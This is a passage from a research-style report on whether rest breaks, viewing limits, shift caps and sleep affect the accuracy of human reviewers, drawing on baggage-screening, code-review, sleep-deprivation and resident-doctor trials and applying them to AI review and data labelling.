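The work records described so far give little support for rest breaks, the usual remedy for tired reviewers. Swedish triage nurses rated calls much the same before and after breaks, and Israeli judges became more lenient after meals, for reasons that remain uncertain. Experiments can better test whether a break restores accuracy or only makes people feel better, because the researchers decide who rests.

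### Feeling better and doing better

*Give me a break!* (Albulescu, Macsinga and colleagues, 2022) combined experiments on breaks of ten minutes or less, covering 22 samples and 2,335 people. In the table, a positive number means the break helped.

| Outcome | Number of samples | Average effect size d (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported vigour | 9 | 0.36 (0.16 to 0.55) |
| Self-reported fatigue | 9 | 0.35 (0.19 to 0.50) |
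| Performance, all tasks | 15 | 0.16 (−0.04 to 0.37) |
| Performance, cognitive tasks | 9 | −0.09 (−0.39 to 0.20) |
| Performance, creative tasks | 3 | 0.38 (0.11 to 0.64) |
| Performance, clerical tasks | 2 | 0.56 (0.01 to 1.12) |

Short breaks clearly made people feel better. But participants know whether they have had a break, so some of the benefit may come from expecting to feel refreshed.

The average effect of breaks on performance was small and not statistically significant. If a reviewer catches 80 of 100 planted errors without a break and the standard deviation is 10, an effect of 0.16 standard deviations means she catches about 82 with a break. The interval runs from no gain to about four extra errors caught. Four of the studies asked people how productive they thought they had been, so the average doesn't measure accuracy alone.

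The result for cognitive tasks, the kind most like AI review, is weaker evidence against breaks than it seems, because three of those experiments gave people only eight to ten seconds off. Across all the studies, the effect size (d) was about 0.07 higher for each extra minute of break. But the shortest breaks all came from one team's memory tests, while some of the longest came from offices and a call centre, so the kind of work may explain part of the difference. Albulescu and colleagues suggest that people may need more than ten minutes to recover from demanding tasks, but they could not test this because they excluded longer breaks.

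In 12 of the 22 samples, the comparison group also had a break or some free time, which could hide a benefit of stopping work. The researchers rated only four of the studies as having a low risk of bias. The meta-analysis is therefore weak evidence that breaks fail to improve accuracy, but it does show that feeling more energetic after a break doesn't prove that people are more accurate.

Studies of workers often measure only how the workers feel. *Individual Determinants of Rest-Break Behavior in Occupational Settings* describes a randomized study in which surgeons who took several short breaks during a three-hour operation felt less tired afterwards. Driving examiners who took breaks between tests also reported less distress and more vigour at the end of the day. These findings are good reasons to give people breaks, but they do not show whether the surgeons made fewer mistakes or the examiners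 passed fewer bad drivers.

Accident records avoid the problem of self-report. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control*, a review, describes a risk index that Simon Folkard and colleagues developed for shift work. The index estimates how the risk of incidents and near misses varies with features of the work schedule, including the minutes since the last break and the length of breaks. Folkard and colleagues found that fatigue and risk followed significantly different trends, so the schedule that leaves people feeling least tired is not necessarily the safest. According to the review, the evidence on how long people can work without a break is contradictory, possibly because the jobs differ so much. Accidents also differ from missed errors in AI review, because someone operating a machine may have an accident while hurrying to finish before a break, even if her judgement is as good as ever.

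### Where the viewing limits came from

Airport security has the best-known limit on continuous viewing. Under a 2015 EU regulation, quoted in CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), people who screen cabin baggage by X-ray "shall normally not spend more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images". They must then not review images for at least ten minutes. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) amended other parts of the 2015 regulation but not this rule.

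The evidence behind the 20-minute limit is hard to trace. In her doctoral thesis, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, Buser (2023) thinks the limit probably comes from laboratory research on vigilance. Her source is a 2019 conversation with an airport security expert.

If she is right, the rule depends on a large extrapolation from the laboratory to the airport. Unlike Mackworth's volunteers, who watched for one simple signal, baggage screeners search cluttered images for many kinds of prohibited item and must decide on every bag. Bombs are extremely rare, but bottles of liquid are fairly common, so screeners do not spend the whole session waiting for something to appear.

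Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report a stricter limit for cervical screening, with breaks every 10 to 15 minutes. They describe both limits as attempts to reduce the vigilance decrement, yet they found only four studies that had looked for it in people doing their real jobs, none of them in cervical screening. Only two of the four existed before 2015, the radar studies of 1944 and 1995, and they disagreed. They did not count a 2016 study of baggage screeners by Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez, which also came after the EU regulation.

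One earlier laboratory study, by Ghylin and colleagues in 2007, did test professional baggage screeners, comparing their performance across four one-hour blocks. After the first hour, screeners detected fewer threats, but they also gave fewer false alarms and answered faster. Their sensitivity did not fall, which suggests that they had raised their threshold for reporting a threat. Because the study compared whole hours, it could not show whether 20 minutes was the right limit for a session.

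A precaution can be reasonable without direct evidence when one missed bomb could kill hundreds of people. But the 20-minute figure is not a known limit of human attention, and it shouldn't be applied to other kinds of review as if it were.

### Testing the airport rule

In *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (2020), Buser, Yanik Sterchi and Adrian Schwaninger tested the rule in a laboratory with 71 professional screeners. One group examined X-ray images for 60 minutes without stopping, while the other took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes. Detection did not decline in either group, and the breaks did not affect it. The screeners who worked without breaks reported more distress.

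Each screener took the test twice, once with threats in one-eighth of the images and once with threats in half of them. False alarms fell after the first 20 minutes when threats were rarer, but rose when threats were common. Tiredness cannot easily explain changes in opposite directions. Buser concludes that the screeners were learning how often threats appeared and adjusting their decision thresholds. A break is unlikely to reverse that kind of learning, and it did not in this experiment.

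However, the experiment had about 35 people in each group, which gave it only an even chance of detecting an overall difference of d = 0.5. The screeners also knew that no passenger would be harmed if they missed something.

Researchers can measure detection at real airports because software projects images of fictional threats onto X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. Meuter and Lacherez used such records for sessions of up to 30 minutes. As Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) report in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, detection stayed stable when screeners examined images slowly. When they examined more than 5.4 a minute, it fell from 94 per cent to 92 per cent after 20 minutes and to 87 per cent after 30. (In her thesis, Buser mentions only a fall of two points.)

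If the larger figure is right, this is the best evidence for the 20-minute rule, since most of the fall came after the point when the rule requires a break. But Meuter and Lacherez had no data on false alarms, so they could not tell whether the screeners had become worse at spotting threats or less willing to flag a bag.

Buser and colleagues then tested longer sessions at an international airport over four months. They randomly assigned screeners to two groups and analysed the 41 who completed at least eight sessions. The 19 in the control group kept to the 20-minute rule. The other 22 could work for up to 60 minutes, or stop earlier if they felt tired or could not concentrate. Together, the two groups examined 436,512 images.

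The two groups detected almost the same share of the fictional threats, 85.5 per cent in the longer sessions and 85.7 per cent in the shorter ones. With so few people, the true difference could have been about four points in either direction, so the comparison rules out a large fall in detection but not a modest one. The longer sessions also averaged only 35 minutes, so about half of the work in them took place during the first 20 minutes. If detection had dropped by four points after that, the group's average would have fallen by only about two.

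The analysis within the longer sessions is more informative. Its model implies the following detection rates for a typical screener. "Early" and "late" mean one standard deviation below and above the average time on task, and "low" and "high" load mean the same for images per minute.

| Load | Early in the session | Late in the session |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 87% | 88% |
| Average | 87% | 85% |
| High | 87% | 81% |

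Only the decline under high load was statistically significant. Screeners also became faster as sessions went on and sent fewer bags for a manual search. Buser and colleagues think the screeners were saving effort by spending less time searching and flagging fewer bags, which would be a change in strategy rather than a loss of ability. They could not confirm this because the records did not show which rejected bags were harmless.

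Load was high for only 15 per cent of the images, so the decline hardly affected the overall average. The screeners examined about seven images a minute at 3.6 seconds each, so they spent only about 25 seconds of every minute deciding about bags and had many short pauses without leaving their seats. An AI reviewer with hundreds of outputs in her queue has no such pauses unless she makes them. The high-load row is therefore a better guide to her work than the average, although checking a bag for four seconds is very different from reviewing a document for ten minutes.

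These results also show how a compulsory break could backfire. Under the airport rule, a reviewer would spend a third of her time away from the queue. If her employer expected the same output without hiring anyone else, she would have to work 50 per cent faster the rest of the time. Both airport studies found that detection fell over a session when people worked fast, so the faster pace could contribute to the decline that the break was meant to prevent.

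Buser and colleagues suggest sessions of 30 to 40 minutes if other airports get similar results. They base this partly on a survey completed by 15 screeners, who on average thought about 32 minutes was the best length and said that continuing became difficult after about 39. Airports also want longer sessions because they make staffing easier, especially where screeners work in a separate room and lose time walking to and from the checkpoint.

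### Should reviewers choose when to stop?

People in the field study's longer-session group could stop whenever they wanted, so the results do not show that an employer could safely require everyone to continue for an hour. The English mammogram study has the same limitation.

A laboratory study by Alain Chavaillaz and colleagues (2019) compared self-chosen breaks with fixed ones. Novices examined baggage images for an hour. Every 20 minutes, one group had a ten-minute break and another had a five-minute break, while a third group took breaks when they wanted. Performance did not differ between the three groups. This supports giving people a choice, but every group could rest, so the study cannot show whether any of the breaks improved accuracy.

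People also differ too much for one limit to suit everyone. In the field study, lasting differences between screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in detection as time on task, load, date and time of day combined. An employer might prevent more missed threats by finding out which screeners need training than by shortening everyone's sessions.

The main argument for compulsory breaks, made by Mitchell and colleagues, is that people may not notice when their judgement is slipping. The field study gives this some support. Screeners ended 129 of the longer sessions for reasons of their own, such as feeling tired. They did not stop sooner when the load was high, even though their detection declined then; if anything, they kept going slightly longer. The evidence is thin because only 15 people ended those sessions, and they may have felt unable to leave while bags were piling up.

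That second explanation would also be a reason for fixed breaks. Albulescu and colleagues point out that workers may feel pressure to continue to avoid looking lazy. A data labeller paid per item loses income whenever she takes a break, so permission to stop means little to her unless the employer also pays for the time. A salaried clinician who controls her own queue is more likely to be free to choose when to stop.

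### Sixty minutes and 400 lines

Programmers often hear that they should review no more than about 400 lines of code at once and stop after an hour. The advice owes much of its popularity to a study that SmartBear, a company selling code-review software, finished in 2006. Over ten months, 50 developers at Cisco used the company's product to review 3.2 million lines of code in 2,500 reviews. Jason Cohen, SmartBear's founder, stressed in an interview with the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that the code was for a real product rather than an academic exercise, which is a strength of the study.

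But SmartBear's own account, AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, derives the one-hour limit from two other recommendations, not from comparing reviewers' first hour with their second. The company recommends that reviewers read at most 400 lines at once and no faster than 400 lines an hour, and concludes that a review should last no more than an hour.

This does not follow, because the two recommendations imply that a 400-line review should last *at least* an hour. A programmer who reads 400 lines at 200 lines an hour obeys both and takes two hours. SmartBear also says that its evidence and many other studies support the limit, and that concentration generally starts to fail after 60 to 90 minutes, but the article gives no figures for this.

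The data support the 400-line limit better, though it is unclear whether tiredness is involved. SmartBear found that defect density (the number of defects found per 1,000 lines) fell sharply in reviews of more than 200 lines. Suppose two programmers each spend an hour on a review and find 15 defects, the rate SmartBear says to expect. If one reads 200 lines and the other 1,000, their defect densities are 75 and 15. Both worked for the same time, but the second programmer spent a fifth as long on each line.

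Something like this may have happened at Cisco. In *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a blog post about the full study, Conley reports that SmartBear found the number of defects per hour did not depend on review size. If so, the problem with large reviews was rushing, and reviewers needed more time rather than a rest.

It was also unclear how many defects the code contained. Conley reports that 61 per cent of a sample of 300 reviews found no defects. Those reviewers may have missed some, or there may have been none to find. Large changes may also contain fewer defects per line because many of them are simple edits, such as renaming something throughout a program. The researchers did not assign changes to reviewers at random or plant errors, so they could not separate these explanations.

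SmartBear recognised the same difficulty in another result. When programmers added notes explaining their changes, reviewers found hardly any defects. Either writing the notes had led programmers to correct their own mistakes, or reading them had made reviewers less critical. The company examined 300 of these reviews, saw reviewers questioning the notes and looking elsewhere in the code, and concluded that the programmers had corrected their mistakes. Conley was not convinced, because the study did not show how often reviewers found defects in the lines that had notes. His doubt matters for AI review because coding agents often supply a fluent explanation with their code.

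Later writers added tiredness as the explanation. A review of SmartBear's book in Dr. Dobb's repeated that effectiveness "plummets" after about an hour and explained, "We get tired." Duerschmid, in *Modern Code Review*, a current course text, teaches that fatigue reduces the discovery of defects to "near zero" after roughly an hour. He cites other research for this, but such a large drop would need very strong evidence. The screeners' and mammogram readers' performance did not drop nearly as much, though their work was different.

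Duerschmid also cites a 2025 study of 212,687 code changes, in which changes of 200 to 400 lines accounted for 66 to 75 per cent of the defects that reviewers found. That share depends on how much of the code came in changes of that size, so it does not show that reviewers became less effective above the 400-line limit.

Small changes are still easier to review. As Duerschmid explains, a reviewer has to keep in mind how the existing program works, what the change does and what a good solution would look like. That is hard with 1,000 lines, even for a well-rested reviewer. The advice to divide large AI-written changes into smaller ones is sound whether or not reviewers tire. But expecting the same reviewer to finish ten small changes in the time she used to spend on one large one would defeat the purpose.

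### Changing tasks instead of resting

The airport rule requires ten minutes away from the images but does not require rest. Screeners can meet it by switching to another task, such as searching bags by hand or telling passengers how to prepare their luggage. The rule is therefore based on the assumption that a change of task works about as well as a break.

The baggage studies did not test this assumption. In the field study, screeners in both groups either changed position or took a break after each session, and the researchers did not compare changing position with taking a break. The experiments on short breaks provide little evidence either, because only one of the 22 samples that Albulescu and colleagues combined tested a break spent on a work-related activity. Of the others, 19 tested breaks without work and two mixed both kinds.

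Albulescu and colleagues cite research linking work-related activities during short breaks with lower well-being and worse mood. If the activities cause these effects, rotation may be a poor substitute for rest in terms of comfort. But people may spend a break catching up on work because they are already under pressure.

The strongest evidence for rotation so far is indirect. Mackworth's volunteers recovered after a telephone call, without being given a rest. A change may be enough when the problem is monotony, but if the problem is mental effort, the new task has to be easier or make different demands. A programmer who switches from reviewing AI-written code to checking an agent's plans is still reading closely and looking for mistakes. Answering a colleague's questions might give her more relief.

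Rotation also disrupts some kinds of work more than others. A baggage screener can leave after any bag because the next bag is unrelated. A programmer who leaves halfway through reviewing a complicated change has to rebuild her understanding when she returns, so it makes more sense for her to rotate after finishing a review than when a timer rings.

Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating reviewers between working with AI and working without it. An employer who tries this should judge it by whether reviewers keep their skills over months, not by their accuracy after ten minutes.

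### Breaks for the reviewer's own sake

Some breaks are justified even if they don't improve accuracy. Content moderators look at violent or abusive material to decide whether a platform should remove it, and some data labellers judge similar material that AI systems produce. A moderator might classify every image correctly throughout her shift and still go home distressed, and her employer's accuracy figures would not show that she had needed a break.

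When the purpose is welfare, the right evidence is how people say they feel, and it favours breaks. The meta-analysis found less fatigue and more vigour, and the laboratory study of baggage screeners found less distress. In the airport study, however, people in the longer sessions felt more engaged than the control group and did not report significantly more distress. They could stop when they wanted, which may have mattered more than session length. But they also had pauses between bags and knew they were taking part in a study, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of choice.

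None of those people were looking at scenes of abuse, though, and recovering from horrifying material may not work the same way as recovering from sustained concentration. If the harm comes from how much disturbing material a moderator sees, a ten-minute break will do little when she still has to review the same number of images. Lowering the daily total would address the cause more directly, as would moving her to harmless material for part of the day, provided that the employer doesn't add the missed images back later. Rotation is therefore more clearly justified as a way to protect moderators than as a way to improve accuracy.

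An employer should also say what each break is for. If a company introduces breaks for moderators by promising fewer errors, and the error rate stays the same, a manager may cancel the breaks even though they were helping the moderators.

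## Long shifts, lost sleep and caps on hours

The laboratory evidence that lost sleep harms attention is strong, but trials of caps on working hours, the obvious remedy, have given conflicting results.

### Hours awake and the body clock

Alertness depends partly on how long a person has been awake, because the pressure to sleep builds all day and only sleep relieves it. It also depends on the body clock, which lowers alertness in the small hours. According to *Sleep, Sleepiness, and Alcohol Use*, losing one to three hours of sleep in a single night can also reduce alertness the next day, and the effects can accumulate over several nights.

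Nabe-Nielsen, Aagaard and colleagues explain in *Permanent night work and risk of injuries* (2026) that night workers stay awake for long periods, do critical tasks when the body clock is at its lowest point, and then sleep less and worse during the day.

None of this involves self-control, so the claim is separate from ego depletion. Someone who stays up all night watching films has used little self-control but will probably react slowly in the morning. The depletion experiments, including the long one by Dang and colleagues, compared groups that should have slept about equally well, so their results are weak evidence for or against an effect of lost sleep.

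### What a night without sleep does

*A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables* (Lim and Dinges, 2010) combined 70 articles, with 1,533 participants in total, on people who had stayed awake for about 24 to 48 hours. In the table, a larger number means a greater loss of performance.

| What the tests measured | Effect size d | Chance that a sleepless person does worse than a rested one |
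|---|---|---|
| Simple attention (lapses) | 0.76 | 70% |
| Working memory (accuracy) | 0.56 | 65% |
| Complex attention (accuracy) | 0.48 | 63% |
| Short-term memory (recall) | 0.38 | 61% |
| Processing speed (accuracy) | 0.25 (not significant) | 57% |
| Reasoning (accuracy) | 0.13 (not significant) | 54% |

Performance dropped most on simple attention tests, which require little more than a quick response to a signal. One explanation is that a dull task doesn't hold people's attention, so they have to make an effort to concentrate. If so, a reviewer's performance at 4 am will drop more when approving routine requests than when investigating an interesting bug.

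The low figure for reasoning is only partly reassuring because it comes from formal tests, such as logic problems. Lim and Dinges left out studies of realistic decision-making because the studies' measures varied too much to combine. A reviewer also has to notice that something is odd before she can reason about it, and noticing depends on attention.

The studies averaged only about 21 people each, so selective publication may have inflated the results, as it did for ego depletion. Lim and Dinges asked eight sleep laboratories for unpublished data. One sent some, six had nothing suitable and one did not reply. Still, this effect passes the test that Lakens applied to the hungry judges, because people already know that a night without sleep makes it hard to concentrate.

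Many reviewers work after a short night's sleep, though few work after a whole night awake. *Impact of one night of sleep restriction on sleepiness and cognitive function* (Wüst, Capdevila and colleagues, 2024) combined 44 studies of a single short night. The 1,087 participants slept just over four hours on average in the short-sleep condition and just over eight in the comparison, according to *Limited Association Between 1-Night Sleep Restriction and Cognitive Performance* (Munz, 2024). After the short night, they had more lapses of attention (d = 0.49) and reacted about 29 milliseconds more slowly (d = 0.51). Wüst and colleagues found no significant effect on working memory, choice reaction time or the ability to hold back a response.

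Munz notes that the analysis had low statistical power and that the reaction-time studies showed signs of publication bias. Attention was not clearly worse after shorter nights than after longer ones, which is odd if lost sleep is the cause, though comparing averages across small studies could easily hide such a link. A short night made people feel much sleepier (d = 0.99), an effect about twice as large as the one on their attention, so reviewers who feel very tired may be performing better than they think.

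An older meta-analysis, *Effects of sleep deprivation on performance* (Pilcher and Huffcutt, 1996), combined 19 studies and found that partial sleep loss did more harm than going without sleep entirely. The newer figures for attention suggest the opposite, at least for one night. Short sleep over several nights could explain some of the difference, since its effects accumulate.

A reviewer who is about to click "approve" out of habit needs to be able to stop. *A meta-analytic investigation of the effect of sleep deprivation on inhibitory control* (accepted December 2024) found a moderate loss of this ability on Go/No-Go and similar tasks, so mistaken approvals out of habit are plausible after a night without sleep. The evidence that one short night causes them is much weaker, but Wüst and colleagues had only seven studies of inhibitory control.

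### Comparisons with alcohol

Safety campaigns often compare tired people with drunk ones. The comparison goes back to *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment* (Dawson and Reid, 1997), which found that moderate fatigue impaired people more than the legal limit of alcohol. *Fatigue*, a later commentary by another team, reported from its own comparison that after 17 to 19 hours awake, people performed as badly as they did with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.05 per cent, or worse.

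Those people had got up at about 6 am, so they had been awake for 17 hours at about 11 pm and 19 hours at 1 am. The comparison therefore mixes time awake with time of day. Someone who got up at noon would reach 17 hours at 5 am, when her body clock would probably make her even less alert.

Falleti, Maruff and colleagues (2003), in *Qualitative similarities in cognitive impairment associated with 24 h of sustained wakefulness*, criticised the earlier comparisons for how they measured change and for ignoring that people get better at a test by repeating it. They designed their own study to control for this practice effect and, as its title indicates, still found similarities between the impairment from 24 hours awake and that from a blood alcohol level of 0.05 per cent.

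A test on real roads suggests a larger effect. *Effects of stimulant drugs on actual and simulated driving* reports that drivers weaved more after a night without sleep, and that the increase was about the same as with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 per cent. Many drives ended early because the driver was too tired to go on.

Each of these comparisons holds only for the task that the researchers used. A sleepless driver who weaves as much as a drunk one does not necessarily have equally impaired judgement. The reviewer who clicks approve at 16:30 has also probably been awake for only nine or ten hours, well short of 17.

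### Accidents on long shifts

Matre, Skogstad and colleagues (2021), in *Safety incidents associated with extended working hours*, reviewed 22 studies of accidents, near-accidents and injuries at work. In the better studies, people who worked more than eight hours a day had no more incidents than those who worked eight or fewer (relative risk 0.93, interval 0.72 to 1.19). Among those who worked more than 12 hours, the risk was 24 per cent higher (interval 11 to 40 per cent). The risk was also 24 per cent higher in weeks of more than 55 hours, but the interval for that estimate included no difference. There was almost no added risk in weeks of 41 to 54 hours.

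Matre and colleagues rated the certainty of this evidence as low or very low. None of the studies assigned hours at random, and 15 of the 22 included people who worked evenings or nights, so the time of day may explain some of the harm attributed to long shifts.

An earlier review, Wagstaff and Sigstad Lie's *Shift and night work and long working hours* (2011), concluded that accident risk at around 12 hours is twice the risk at eight. The two reviews differ on when the risk starts to rise, but their figures for long shifts may be compatible. If the risk stayed level for eight hours and then climbed steadily until it had doubled at the twelfth, the average risk per hour over the whole shift would be only about 17 per cent higher than over the first eight hours ((8 × 1 + 4 × 1.5) ÷ 12 ≈ 1.17).

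Some of the added risk may come from spending more hours at work rather than from tiredness. Härmä, Koskinen and colleagues (2020), in *Characteristics of working hours and the risk of occupational injuries*, compared days when Finnish hospital staff were injured with other days in the same people's records. The odds of injury were 23 per cent higher on shifts of 12 hours or more. But a 12-hour shift gives someone 50 per cent more time to get hurt than an eight-hour one, which could explain the whole increase. This was one of the three better studies behind the 24 per cent figure for long days.

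A Norwegian study by Kysnes, Harris and colleagues (2026), *Associations between shift work characteristics and work-related accidents and dozing off*, matched a hospital's working-time records to a survey of 1,195 staff. Each extra shift of at least 12 hours in a year was associated with about 20 per cent more accidents that harmed patients, equipment or the workers themselves. Staff averaged about 159 shifts a year, so if long shifts alone caused the increase, one long shift would have to cause as many accidents as about 30 ordinary ones. More probably, the people who had to work long shifts also had other problems that contributed to accidents, such as a short-staffed ward.

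### Accidents on night shifts

The evidence that night shifts are more dangerous is inconsistent, although it should be clear if tiredness is the main cause of accidents. In the Norwegian hospital, people who worked more nights dozed off more often at work and on the drive home, but did not report more accidents. In the Finnish data, the odds of injury were no higher during a night shift, but 33 per cent higher on a shift that followed one.

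Nabe-Nielsen and colleagues had far more data, covering 192,711 Danish hospital employees and 87,185 injuries that needed hospital treatment. Permanent night workers had about the same injury rate as permanent day workers, although the researchers had expected them to do worse. The rate was 37 per cent higher among people who rotated between days, evenings and nights than among permanent night workers.

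Permanent night workers may get used to the hours, though Nabe-Nielsen and colleagues cite an estimate that only 21 per cent adjust their body clocks enough to benefit. People who cope badly with nights probably give them up. A ward may also involve fewer risky tasks at 3 am than at noon. The study therefore does not show that moving everyone from rotating shifts to permanent nights would prevent injuries.

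Moen, Lie and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature in *Association of non-standard working time arrangements with safety incidents* and concluded that evening and night shifts appear to increase the risk of incidents, but with low to very low certainty. These accident records would not include a nurse who misses things on a monitor without anyone noticing.

### Four trials of shorter hours for doctors

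American hospitals have provided the best tests of a cap on hours, because researchers could randomly assign schedules to residents (doctors in training). Many residents work shifts of 24 hours or more. Barger and colleagues surveyed 2,737 first-year residents every month for *Impact of Extended-Duration Shifts on Medical Errors, Adverse Events, and Attentional Failures*. In months with five or more such shifts, the odds that residents reported a serious error due to fatigue were 7.5 times as high as in months with none. But the residents themselves judged whether fatigue had caused an error, and someone who has just worked 24 hours is likely to blame fatigue.

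Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues (2020), in *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*, describe three earlier trials as well as their own:

- **The 2004 trial.** Landrigan's team compared two schedules for first-year residents in intensive care at one hospital. They made 36 per cent more serious errors on the schedule with frequent shifts of 24 hours or more than on one with a limit of 16 hours.
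- **FIRST.** This trial randomly assigned surgical training programmes across the country to follow or relax the limits on shifts. Deaths and serious complications did not change.
- **iCOMPARE.** This trial randomly assigned internal medicine programmes to allow or prohibit extended shifts. Deaths among patients did not change.
- **ROSTERS.** Landrigan and colleagues tested a 16-hour limit in six children's intensive care units. The residents made more serious errors on the shorter shifts.

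Brigham and Women's Hospital's press release *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers* gives the 2004 result as 36 per cent fewer errors on the shorter schedule. If residents instead made 36 per cent more errors on the longer schedule, the reduction was 26 per cent (1 ÷ 1.36 ≈ 0.74). Matre and colleagues included the trial in their review and rated it at high risk of bias.

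FIRST and iCOMPARE were much broader, but deaths are an insensitive measure of tired doctors' mistakes, because most errors do not kill and nurses, pharmacists and senior doctors catch many before they do harm. Landrigan and colleagues also point out that first-year surgical residents spend little of their time operating, and that neither trial specified how hospitals should replace the long shifts. The two trials are good evidence that the limits did not save many lives, but they can't show whether residents made fewer mistakes.

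Policy has changed with the evidence. The body that accredits American residency programmes banned shifts of more than 16 hours for first-year residents in 2011, then allowed 24 hours or more again in 2017, after the FIRST trial. Zona Medica's *Study finds that limiting resident-physician work hours improved patient safety outcomes* describes surveys from 2002–2007 and 2014–2017 whose results favoured the limit. The surveys were up to 15 years apart, so many other things in hospitals could have changed between them.

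ROSTERS measured errors most thoroughly. Each unit used each of the two schedules for eight months, in random order, with four months to settle in beforehand. Doctors followed the residents around the clock and nurses checked patients' charts. Two other doctors, who did not know which schedule was in force, then classified each suspected error. The study covered 7,099 admissions.

| Measure | Shifts of 24 hours or more | Shifts of 16 hours or less |
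|---|---|---|
| Residents' working hours per week | 68.4 | 61.9 |
| Residents' hours of sleep per week | 49.1 | 52.9 |
| 24-hour periods with under four hours' sleep | 25% | 9% |
| Patients per resident | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| Residents' serious errors per 1,000 patient-days | 79.0 | 97.1 |
| All staff's serious errors per 1,000 patient-days | 131.5 | 181.3 |

After adjustment for differences between the units and periods, residents made 53 per cent more serious errors on the shorter shifts (interval 37 to 72 per cent). Landrigan and colleagues had predicted fewer serious errors on those shifts.

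### Why better-rested doctors made more errors

The shorter shifts did reduce tiredness. Residents slept about half an hour more a night and did better on attention tests. Something else must have outweighed the benefit.

More frequent handovers may have done some harm in ROSTERS, but they are unlikely to be the main cause of the rise in errors. Shorter shifts mean that doctors pass patients on to colleagues more often, and information can get lost. However, evening handovers increased in all six units, while errors rose in only three. In the 2004 trial, errors fell even though handovers increased.

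Landrigan and colleagues think workload is the more likely explanation. In 2004 the hospital had added a fourth resident to the usual three, so that each still had about the same number of patients. The ROSTERS units did not have to keep that number steady, and it rose by 31 per cent. Errors rose in the three units where residents had the most patients to begin with, and fell in the unit where they had the fewest. According to Brigham and Women's Hospital, the starting number ranged from four or five patients per resident to ten.

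However, the researchers explored this explanation only after their prediction had failed, and the statistical evidence for it is weak. When they adjusted for the exact number of patients per resident, the shorter shifts appeared to cut errors by 46 per cent. When they divided workload into four bands, the apparent cut was 26 per cent, and with three bands the shorter shifts appeared to increase errors by 32 per cent. Six units are too few to separate the effect of workload from the effects of other differences between the units.

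Other staff made about 53 errors per 1,000 patient-days when residents worked long shifts and 84 when they worked short ones, a rise of some 60 per cent. These figures come from subtracting the residents' errors from the total. As far as the trial describes, nurses and senior doctors had not changed their hours, so either the residents' schedule affected the whole unit or something else changed at the same time. Overstretched residents could create extra work and confusion for other staff.

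Even so, the contrast between the 2004 study and ROSTERS is the most useful result for employers. Similar shift limits were associated with fewer errors in the 2004 study, where the hospital added a doctor, and with more errors in ROSTERS, where the workload rose. An employer that caps hours should therefore count the items each reviewer has to handle before and after the change.

### Which AI reviewers work in these conditions

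The closest match in AI review is round-the-clock monitoring, in which someone watches running agents through the night and waits for a rare alarm. Lost sleep does the most harm to this kind of simple, monotonous attention. Replacing two 12-hour shifts with three eight-hour shifts would remove the last four hours of each shift, when the risk of accidents may be rising. The total workload would stay at 24 hours a day. A cap on weekly hours, however, requires more staff or leaves each person with more to do.

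Even with three shifts, somebody is still watching at 5 am. A company with offices in several time zones could hand the work to people in an office where it is daytime. A smaller company could stop agents from taking risky actions overnight, so the tired reviewer would have less to catch.

Shorter shifts also mean more handovers. Suppose an agent's odd behaviour develops over three days, and each handover has a 95 per cent chance of passing on an important detail. With two handovers a day, the probability that the detail survives all six is 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent. With three a day, there are nine handovers and the probability falls to 63 per cent. A shared written log could prevent much of this loss if the next person reads it.

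Hours are harder to cap for on-call incident response. An engineer who answers an alert at 3 am may be on duty for only an hour, but she has already worked a full day and slept for perhaps three hours. *Sleep, Sleepiness, and Alcohol Use* reports that noises that interrupt sleep reduce alertness the next day, even when total sleep stays the same. A limit on shift length would not account for the earlier workday or the interrupted sleep. A better rule would let her start late that morning and give the following night's calls to someone else, to protect her sleep.

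Handing over during an incident is riskier than handing over at the end of a quiet watch, because the engineer who has been working on the problem knows what she has tried and why. It makes sense to let her finish a short incident. If an incident lasts all night, a rested colleague could join her well before she leaves.

Outsourced data labelling also resembles the conditions in the sleep studies, if labellers work through repetitive items overnight to suit a client in another time zone. A cap on hours would cause almost no handover problems, since each item is usually separate from the last. The simplest remedy is to move the work to the daytime, because most labelling can wait until morning. Where night work is unavoidable, the Danish data give some reason not to rotate people between days and nights, though the finding is about hospital injuries and may not apply to labelling errors.

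*Sleep-inducing algorithms* counts gig work, in which people take on jobs one at a time, as a form of non-standard hours, alongside night shifts. A cap on hours could fail for gig labellers who are paid per item, because they can keep earning by logging in to another platform when they reach the limit on one. Each platform would then record a short shift, even for someone who had worked all night.

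A daytime reviewer on an eight-hour shift works in none of these conditions. She has usually slept at night and stops long before she has been awake for 17 hours. Matre and colleagues found no clear rise in risk even among people who worked somewhat longer. She may still arrive after a bad night because of a baby or an illness. A cap on hours can't help with that, but letting her postpone high-stakes reviews for a day might.

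A stricter cap could backfire for her in the same way as a compulsory break. If her employer cut her day from eight hours to six and expected the same output, she would have to review 33 per cent more items an hour. That increase is about as large as the rise in patients per resident in ROSTERS.

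## Missing rare errors, and the use of planted test items

Even a well-rested reviewer who has just started her shift can miss an error because errors are rare. This is called the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence means the share of items that contain a target. Breaks don't change how often errors appear, but an organisation can make them appear more often by planting known errors in the review queue.

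### Rare targets in short and long sessions

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search images in a mock baggage check. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that they missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in 100 did. Unlike the signals in Mackworth's clock test, each image stayed on the screen until the person answered.

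Someone who meets a target in only one image out of 100 has to look at many images, so long work might have contributed to the misses. Other experiments show that rarity alone is enough to cause misses. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed one in which 39 students judged whether white blood cells were cancerous. The students worked through 21 blocks of 48 images. Before each block, the experimenters told them whether 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the cells would be cancerous. The blocks came in random order, so the students were about equally tired at each percentage, but they missed cancerous cells more often when those cells were rarer.

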